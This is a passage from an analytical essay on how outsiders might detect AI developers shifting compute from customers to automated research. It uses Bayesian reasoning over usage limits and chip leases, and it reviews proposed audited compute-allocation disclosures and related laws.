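The restart of training may be more informative than the pause, because the developer then needs its chips back by a known date and can't leave them serving customers for convenience. If the unchanged model slows down at the restart, in quiet hours as well as busy ones, and rivals' models don't, the developer is probably moving chips from customers back to research. If nothing changes at the pause or the restart, the chips most likely never left research.

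## How much should a shortage change an outsider's estimate?

A shortage is evidence of diversion only if shortages are more common when developers divert compute than when they don't. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of seeing a symptom if the developer is diverting compute, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. An outsider turns the earlier estimate into odds and multiplies:

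odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

### Two illustrations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is diverting compute in a given quarter. Suppose also that tight limits appear in 90% of quarters with diversion and in 70% of other quarters, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.29. Seeing tight limits moves the outsider's odds from 1:9 to 1:7, which raises the estimate to 12.5%.

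Counting quarters gives the same answer. Out of 100 quarters, 10 involve diversion, and 9 of those have tight limits. Tight limits also occur in 63 of the other 90. So an outsider who sees tight limits could be in any of 72 quarters, and only 9 of those involve diversion.

Now suppose the outsider sees a rarer pattern, which appears in half of the quarters with diversion and a tenth of the others. It is five times as likely under diversion. Out of 100 quarters, 5 with diversion and 9 without would show it, so the estimate rises from 10% to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

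| Estimate before | After tight limits (ratio 1.29) | After the rarer pattern (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 9% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| 30% | 36% | 68% |

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence, and the 15 episodes counted earlier are too few and too unrepresentative to provide one. A developer's stated plans help a little. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that its business depends on "closing the loop", so an outsider should start with a higher estimate for Anthropic than for a company that mainly resells other developers' models.

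The 70% is meant for a year like 2026, when most sellers of AI services were short of chips. If chips were plentiful and tight limits appeared in only 20% of ordinary quarters, the ratio would be 4.5, and the same limits would raise a 10% estimate to 33%. Limits may therefore become more informative if the market loosens. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported signs of loosening in November 2026, describing a sudden excess of supply.

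### Patterns that are likelier under diversion

If **total compute rises while tokens served stall** and usage limits stay tight, the new chips are probably being used for something else, since customers' requests normally fill new chips during a shortage. Epoch AI's fleet estimates and companies' accounts show the growth in compute. Google publishes token counts, and OpenAI has released some for its API. Where token counts are missing, revenue per dollar of compute is a rough substitute.

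Anthropic's figures show how easily the substitute misleads. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months, which leaves about $16.7 billion for the third quarter. The compute bill that quarter was nearly $10 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore fell to about $1.70, because compute spending grew by roughly 80% from the previous quarter while revenue grew by 44%.

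This looks like the start of the pattern, but it has ordinary explanations. Anthropic warned investors that new hardware would arrive ahead of the revenue it supports. Its token prices also fell, by 49% since late August according to Parekh, so flat revenue would mean about twice as many tokens. Even the number of tokens served could stop growing for innocent reasons, such as customers moving to larger models or longer documents, which take more compute per token.

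**Limits persist after new capacity arrives.** Outsiders can check for this by comparing announced delivery dates with the limits on developers' help pages. Anthropic eased its limits when it leased Colossus 1 in May, which suggested that ordinary demand had caused the shortage. A larger test was due in December 2026, when SpaceX expected to finish delivering the capacity Anthropic has rented since. The full payment is $3.1 billion a month, up from the original $1.25 billion reported in SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison 2026). If Anthropic was still paying the original amount in the third quarter, the increase would add more than half to its compute bill.

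An innocent explanation is that demand has grown in the meantime. Demand growing as fast as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would use up an increase of that size in under four months, so the first few weeks after delivery are the most informative. New chips may also replace old ones whose lease is ending.

Published allowances, status pages and independent speed tests show when one developer tightens its limits while rivals loosen theirs. This pattern rules out a shortage that affects every developer equally, but a company can also run short because its product is popular or because it bought too few chips, rather than because it moved computing power to internal research.

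Part of this pattern appeared in April 2026. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) found the strain sharpest at Anthropic, where frequent downtime was pushing some business customers to competitors. OpenAI's Codex offered more use for the money than Claude Code, and Heim told Scientific American that this was because OpenAI had more compute. A popular new model produces the same contrast, because it draws customers away from rivals and leaves those rivals with spare chips. If revenue or downloads surge before the limits tighten, demand is the better explanation.

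**Research activity rises at the same time.** In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research, and think outsiders could start by estimating two of them, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute, from public sources. Developers also publish their own figures. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

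Writing code takes few chips, so these figures can rise sharply without affecting customers. They also tend to rise when customer demand does, because a better model is more useful to both customers and researchers. A new release could produce tight usage limits and busy research agents in the same month without any computing power being diverted from customers. Extra experiments or a jump in research spending would be better evidence of diversion, although accounts show spending only months later.

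Chan and colleagues warn that no single measurement tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. If each of the four patterns were twice as likely under diversion and they were independent, all four together would raise a 10% estimate to 64%. But a popular new model could explain both of the last two patterns. If those two together were only twice as likely under diversion, the estimate would rise to 47%.

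### False alarms

Sudden rises in demand are the main source of false alarms because developers buy compute long before they use it. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its compute "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". It can rent more at short notice, but usually at a higher price.

In the first quarter of 2026 its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80 times, while it had planned for 10, according to a speech by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Suppose its capacity had followed the plan exactly and it had no spare chips at the start of the quarter:

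capacity as a fraction of demand after one quarter: (10 ÷ 80)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59

Anthropic would have turned away about 40% of requests. If demand had matched its forecast, it would have had to move 40% of its serving chips to research to cause the same shortage. Given the share of its compute used for serving in early 2026, that is about 11% of all its compute. An outsider can therefore mistake a forecasting error for a very large diversion of compute to research.

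Watching many companies also produces false alarms. An outsider who follows five developers for a year sees 20 developer-quarters. If a pattern appears by chance in a tenth of ordinary quarters, the outsider has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once even if no developer diverts computing power. The outsider should therefore write down the patterns, and how much each would change the estimate, before looking for them. Otherwise the most suspicious quarter of the year will seem more important than it is.

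### Misses

In the first illustration, a quarter without tight limits would lower the estimate from 10% to 3.6%. This assumes that nine in ten diversions lead to tight limits, which is probably too high. As the capacity formula showed earlier, growth in the fleet can make up for a falling serving share. Suppose instead that limits were tight in only 60% of quarters with a diversion and 70% of other quarters. Tight limits would then slightly lower the estimate, to 8.7%, and a quarter without them would raise it to 12.9%. Limits could be tight less often during diversions because a developer can move chips most easily when it has some to spare.

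Efficiency gains can hide a large shift of computing power to research. Anthropic says Opus 5.5, released in September, cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency, "while preserving our margins". If its margins held, its own cost per task must have fallen by about as much. With the same number of tasks, Anthropic could then have moved about 40% of the chips doing that work to research without refusing a request. Demand probably grew, which would have used up some of the saving. Outsiders can't easily check the company's figures.

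The agents themselves may use too few chips for customers to notice. The 30,000 agents that Anthropic counted in August would occupy less than 5% of its fleet, on the rough estimate given earlier. A fleet that grows 3.4-fold a year adds 5% in about two weeks, so a developer could run that many agents on the new chips alone. It would need far more compute if the agents' ideas required many extra experiments, but it could still take that compute from other research, for example by delaying a training run, before it reduced service to customers.

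### Developers with chips to rent

If a developer expected automated research to speed up sharply, it would have a strong reason to keep every chip it could use. A developer that rents chips to others therefore seems to expect those chips to add little to its own research.

SpaceX's deal with Anthropic is the largest example. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI developer, now called SpaceXAI, had 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each chip in Colossus 1 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, SpaceX rented out about a third of that capacity. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called the deal "a blow to the idea that Grok will remain a frontier model", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

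SpaceX's lease to Anthropic counts against a research takeoff at SpaceXAI in May 2026, even if Colossus 1's mixture of chips made it a poor place to train Grok. Mixed chips can still run agents and small experiments, which a developer in the middle of a takeoff would want. The prospectus also says the deal covers capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. The lease does not count against a takeoff at Anthropic, which received the chips, or in the industry as a whole.

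The contract weakens the evidence a little. Either side can end it on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX gave up its chips for months rather than years. If SpaceX took chips back while rents were high and kept them for itself, outsiders could infer that it had probably found a better use for them in its own research.

SpaceX's behaviour late in the year suggested the opposite. After news that Anthropic might not extend its lease past mid-2027, Musk said SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX was already offering new tenants about 50,000 of the H200 chips that Anthropic rents, at about $5 an hour. A company that wanted the chips for its own research would not have advertised them. Neither company had confirmed that Anthropic would give them up, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ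 nhiệt* (2026), and Musk says Anthropic wants to rent much more. Even if Anthropic does give them up, it may only be replacing old chips with newer ones.

In a second case, Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Meta planned to sell spare compute to other companies. Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) takes this as a sign that too few people used Meta's own models. Weak demand explains why Meta had spare serving chips, but not why it would sell them instead of giving them to its researchers. The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's playbook and builds a cloud business* concludes that building better models was apparently not a strong enough reason to keep the chips.

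A company may sell computing power even when its own researchers are short of it, because a contract can bring in years of revenue. Google has agreed to supply Anthropic with at least $114.5 billion of computing capacity between 2026 and 2033. It also cut one team's compute in favour of another project. The team's leader, Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid $2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, soon left for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

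The reports of December 2026 are weaker evidence. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* relies on brokers who said AI startups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, a Taiwanese account of that report, says one of these startups was well known and earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Another broker had expected companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. Such gaps are normal for a startup that trains one model at a time. The reports don't say that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the companies most likely to automate their research first, had servers to spare.

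The size of the clusters on offer also matters. Musk said in November that rents were rising for large, well-connected clusters and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips. He has an interest as a seller, but SemiAnalysis also reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters. If leading developers had badly needed compute to run agents, they could have rented the small clusters and kept the price up. The fall in price is therefore evidence against a takeoff that depends on huge numbers of agents, but only slight evidence, because a developer might not trust a small provider to keep an unreleased model secure, and agents may need few chips anyway.

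Evidence of spare chips can be weighed the same way as a shortage, again with invented numbers. Suppose a developer would rent out a third of its fleet in 10% of quarters during a research takeoff and in 40% of other quarters. An outsider who had put the chance of a takeoff at 10% would lower it to 2.7% after seeing such a rental. A lease of older chips, or of a cluster between training runs, might occur in 20% of takeoff quarters and 30% of others, so seeing one would lower the estimate only to about 7%.

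### Diversion without automation

A developer may move chips from serving customers to an ordinary large training run, with people doing most of the research. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 from its API in 2025 was probably an example of this. The chance that a developer is diverting compute to automated research is therefore lower than the chance that it is diverting compute at all. Suppose a third of diversions serve automated research, another invented figure. The pattern that raised the chance of diversion to 36% would then put the chance of diversion for automated research at 12%.

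Timing helps somewhat in distinguishing a training run from automated research. A training run usually ends after weeks or months, and the developer can then return the chips to customers. A new model normally follows. Agents and the experiments they start could use more compute every month, so limits that stayed tight through several model launches would fit automated research better than limits that eased after each one.

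The size of the site matters too. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were looking for data centres of only 20 to 30 megawatts to meet demand for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. If a developer took chips from small sites, it could hardly be using them for a large training run. It might be running agents there, or generating training data for an ordinary model. Outsiders seldom know which site handles their requests, so they would need a leak or a statement from the developer to use this clue.

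A large training run doesn't rule out automation either, because agents may have designed the model or chosen its training data. The run would use the same number of chips whether or not they did. To find out who did the research, outsiders need information about the work itself, such as how much of it people still direct.

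## What disclosures would show the division of computing power directly?

AI developers probably keep detailed records of how they use their chips, because they need this information to control costs and plan data centres. If they published a summary, outsiders would no longer have to infer the division of compute from usage limits, prices or the patterns described above. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the properties of AI development that can be verified now or in the near future.

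Two proposals from 2026 describe such a summary in detail. In March, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, included one among their 14 measurements of research automation. In November, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a plan for regular, audited reports.

### Metric 12

Under metric 12 on Chan and colleagues' list, the "distribution of compute usage", a developer would report how much computation it used for seven activities: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment (serving customers). The three kinds of training are successive stages in making one model.

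Internal inference grows as a company grows, so Chan and colleagues compare it with the inference that serves customers. If both grow at the same rate, the company is probably just getting bigger. If internal inference grows faster, AI is probably doing more of the research. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, in H100-equivalents.

| Case | All compute | Serving customers | Internal inference | Internal ÷ external |
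|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 40,000 | 0.10 |
| Growth only | 1,400,000 | 560,000 | 56,000 | 0.10 |
| New chips go to agents | 1,400,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0.50 |
| Diversion to agents | 1,400,000 | 300,000 | 240,000 | 0.80 |

The ratio rises sharply in the last two cases, but customers lose compute only in the last. The ratio is therefore a sign of automation, and outsiders would also need to know the amount of serving compute to detect a diversion. Metric 12 would provide that figure, because it covers amounts as well as proportions.

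The result also depends on what a developer counts as internal inference. If only research agents count, Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* implies a ratio of 0.14 in 2026. Generating synthetic training data is also inference, and including it raises the ratio to 0.86. By the last quarter of 2027, the two implied ratios are 0.46 and 2.15. Either definition would reveal the change if a developer used it consistently, but nobody could compare developers that used different definitions. Chan and colleagues list inconsistent categories as one of the metric's main limits.

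The unit also matters. Metric 12 counts arithmetic operations, which can understate the share of chips serving customers because those chips often spend much of their time waiting for memory. Suppose a developer splits its chips evenly between serving customers and training, and the serving chips reach 10% of their peak arithmetic speed while the training chips reach 30%. Only a quarter of the operations would be for customers. A report in chip-hours would show half, which is closer to what an outsider wants to know.

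Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of the metric as moderate to high. Companies plan large pre-training runs months ahead and reserve hardware for them, so they should already have much of the information. Other computing work is harder to sort, and Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label the jobs that staff send to a cluster and another to label the logs of internal agents and chats.

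Even accurate figures would need interpretation. A software improvement can cut the compute an activity needs, so a smaller share doesn't always mean less work. Chan and colleagues also warn that market conditions and investors' demands affect the balance between internal and external inference. They add that many of their metrics record automation only after it has happened.

Another of their metrics, the capital share, is easier to calculate:

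capital share = compute costs for research ÷ all research spending

This metric should rise as agents take over work that people did. It would also rise if chip rents went up or the developer started a larger training run, so Chan and colleagues suggest reading it together with metric 12, which separates inference from training.

The main obstacle to publication is commercial. Chan and colleagues rate metric 12 as highly sensitive because rivals could learn from it how much compute a developer has and how productively its researchers use it. Many leading companies stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track the metric themselves and governments to set up confidential reporting, perhaps with published totals for the whole industry. Until then, outsiders would have to rely on estimates like Epoch AI's.

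Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a diversion at one company. If five developers of equal size each gave customers 40% of their compute, and one of them cut its share to 30%, the industry figure would fall only to 38%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's serving shares recently moved in opposite directions, and those changes would have partly cancelled out in a combined figure.

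### Logging every workload

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors check the reports, ideally with government support. He wants this mainly for "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. He would prefer the reports to be public but does not consider this essential. If only auditors and officials saw them, customers and investors would still have to rely on indirect signs such as shrinking service capacity.

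*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would produce such a report. Dean also wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*.

The company would begin by logging every workload and the chip-hours it used, and would classify each one as research and development, external inference, internal inference, or monitoring. The log would also record who ran the job, when, and on which kind of chip. For inference, it would include the model, the number of tokens, whether the output was later used in training, and the text of the conversation unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

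Entries for research jobs would also identify the agent that started the job, if one did, and entries for internal inference would point to any research jobs that the agent launched. A developer could use this log to calculate how much of its research compute went to jobs started by agents. That would help to distinguish automated research from an ordinary training run, which outsiders can hardly do from the size or timing of a shortage. However, Dean and Larsen don't include this figure in the public report.

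Next, the company would convert its chip-hours into a single unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion can substantially change the customers' share, because developers can serve customers on older chips while they train on the newest. Suppose a company has 100,000 old chips serving customers and 100,000 new ones doing research. Customers get 29% of the compute if a new chip counts as 2.5 old ones, but 20% if it counts as four. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

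The company would then sort the work into capabilities research and everything else, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Capabilities research is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experiments, training data, training runs and the agents that support them. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the category precisely. This imprecision matters less for judging whether customers are losing compute than it does for pacing, because safety and capabilities experiments both use chips that could have served customers.

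Finally, the company would estimate how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. Its internal summary might look like the middle column of the table. The figures illustrate the format and don't come from any real company.

| Use of compute | Example | After moving compute out of capabilities research |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customers' use that also feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
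| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The example has no separate line for internal inference, although Dean and Larsen define the term. Their definition includes evaluating models and the practice attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which Chan and colleagues would probably put under other headings. An outsider who saw only the summary couldn't calculate Chan and colleagues' ratio or tell whether a company gave its chips to agents or to a training run.

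The idle line may be the most useful one for customers. Suppose that 4 of the 7 percentage points of idle compute in the example were spare servers for customers. The service would then be running at about 83% of its capacity (19 ÷ 23). If the company moved the spare servers to research, serving would stay at 19%, idle compute would fall to 3%, and capabilities research would rise to 68%. Customers would start to face queues and outages at busy hours, even though the share of compute serving them had not changed.

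Percentages also leave out growth in total computing power, which can make up for a fall in the share that serves customers. To find out whether customers had lost capacity, outsiders would need the total in H100-equivalents too. The company would have that number, because it would add up the chip-hours to calculate the percentages.

### Publishing and auditing the figures

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks. It would give the division of compute, the method behind it, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The company would pick them at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

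A sample of 30 can reveal large sorting errors. If a fraction q of the compute in that category belongs elsewhere, the chance that at least one such project appears is:

1 − (1 − q)^30

The chance is 96% if q is 10% and 45% if q is 2%. Readers would also have to recognise the error from a short description. The sample covers only research, so it can't show whether the serving figure is right, and the auditor would have to check that.

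According to Lifland, auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see follows the claimed division, and that the company has no other compute they can't see. This would be a much stronger check than most company statements get now. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI model developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21% of them with the information released alongside them. The usual problems were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the method and no access to the test conditions. If a developer published a pie chart of its compute without describing its method or having the chart audited, the chart would probably have the same problems.

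Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand a company determined to get around it. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, the true serving share behind a reported 19% could be anywhere from 13% to 25%. A single report could then miss a diversion of 5 percentage points but would catch one of 15, the fall Dean forecasts between 2026 and late 2027. Comparing reports from different two-week periods would work better than reading one, since a constant error would not hide a change.

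Companies could still misreport their use of compute, by accident or on purpose. Dean and Larsen want legal consequences for false reports partly because a chief executive and board would then have a reason to check the figures. They would first put the report in the safety framework that California law already requires large developers to publish, and later move it into financial filings or a regulation with real penalties.

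### The opposite direction

The plan is meant to verify that a company has moved compute away from capabilities research. Customers would benefit most, getting 2.7 times as much compute from the same fleet in the reallocated example. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail. Their estimate depends on their view of how fast automated research would go, but the logging method does not.

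The same report can show whether compute is moving towards customers or away from them. Voluntary reports would be less useful for detecting a shift away, because companies would be much keener to publish when they were giving customers more compute than when they were giving them less. If a developer reported its division of compute every two weeks for months and then stopped, outsiders would have reason to suspect that it was diverting compute from customers, although it might only have tired of the expense or of informing its rivals.

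An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, included the option of requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference for a time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want the government and the public to know more about automated research. If that research crossed a danger threshold, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. They support disclosure even though they are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

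### What companies already have to disclose

None of the main legal and voluntary channels in December 2026 appears to require a developer to publish how it divides compute between customers and research. Company accounts come closest, and Anthropic's were enough to work out an upper limit for its serving share. But according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's accounts put any internal use of Claude under research and development, along with training, so nobody can use them to calculate the ratio of internal to external inference. Anthropic also doesn't say how much of its compute each family of chips supplies, so outsiders can't reliably convert its compute spending into H100-equivalents.

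Accounts also average over long periods. A listed company in the United States reports every quarter, or about 13 weeks. If a developer cut its serving compute by 25% for the last two weeks, the quarterly figure would fall by less than 4%. A report covering only those two weeks would show the full 25%. OpenAI has not even published a prospectus.

Chan and colleagues quote the requirement in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) that large developers describe how they manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz says that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use published safety frameworks and reports on models, the risks of internal use, and incidents. A developer could state in its framework how much compute its agents use, but neither description suggests that it has to. Dean and Larsen's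 idea of starting there would rely on companies volunteering the figures.

Federal law could also close that route. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026, which would apply much the same approach nationally. Mowshowitz, writing before he had studied the full bill, said it would permanently override state laws. If it passed in that form, a company might no longer face any state penalty for incorrect compute figures in its California framework.

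Chan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train the models it covers. Each figure covers only one model's training and leaves out the compute used for experiments, agents and customers. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, so even exact figures for every released model would have left most of the division of its computing power unknown.

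### Outside evaluators

People who work inside a company can see information that its filings don't contain. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts with access like an employee's. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and talk to staff. OpenAI said the first assessments would focus on alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and safeguards, so the division of compute is outside their stated focus. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz argues that the access falls short of what Altman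 promised in September. An evaluator with true employee-level access could presumably see OpenAI's internal dashboard of chip use.

An outside evaluator that saw the figures might not be free to publish them. Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A developer could reasonably call its compute figures confidential, given how sensitive Chan and colleagues consider them. Redactions similarly limited METR's assessment of Anthropic.

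According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested them as a way to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A sudden improvement might be a sign that research had sped up, but it would not show how many chips the research used or where they came from.

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would go further. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None explicitly requires companies to report how they divide their compute, but *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Lifland argues that nobody could verify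 such a wait without knowing what all the company's chips were doing. An auditor would have to distinguish internal jobs from customers' requests and check that no internal job was running the restricted model. A law built on Amodei's principles might therefore oblige companies to collect figures on how they divide their compute, even if it never required them to publish those figures.

Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. As with the training pauses in August and September, outsiders can't tell where any freed chips went. Anthropic's quarterly accounts will combine those weeks with others, whereas a report every two weeks would have covered the delay three times.
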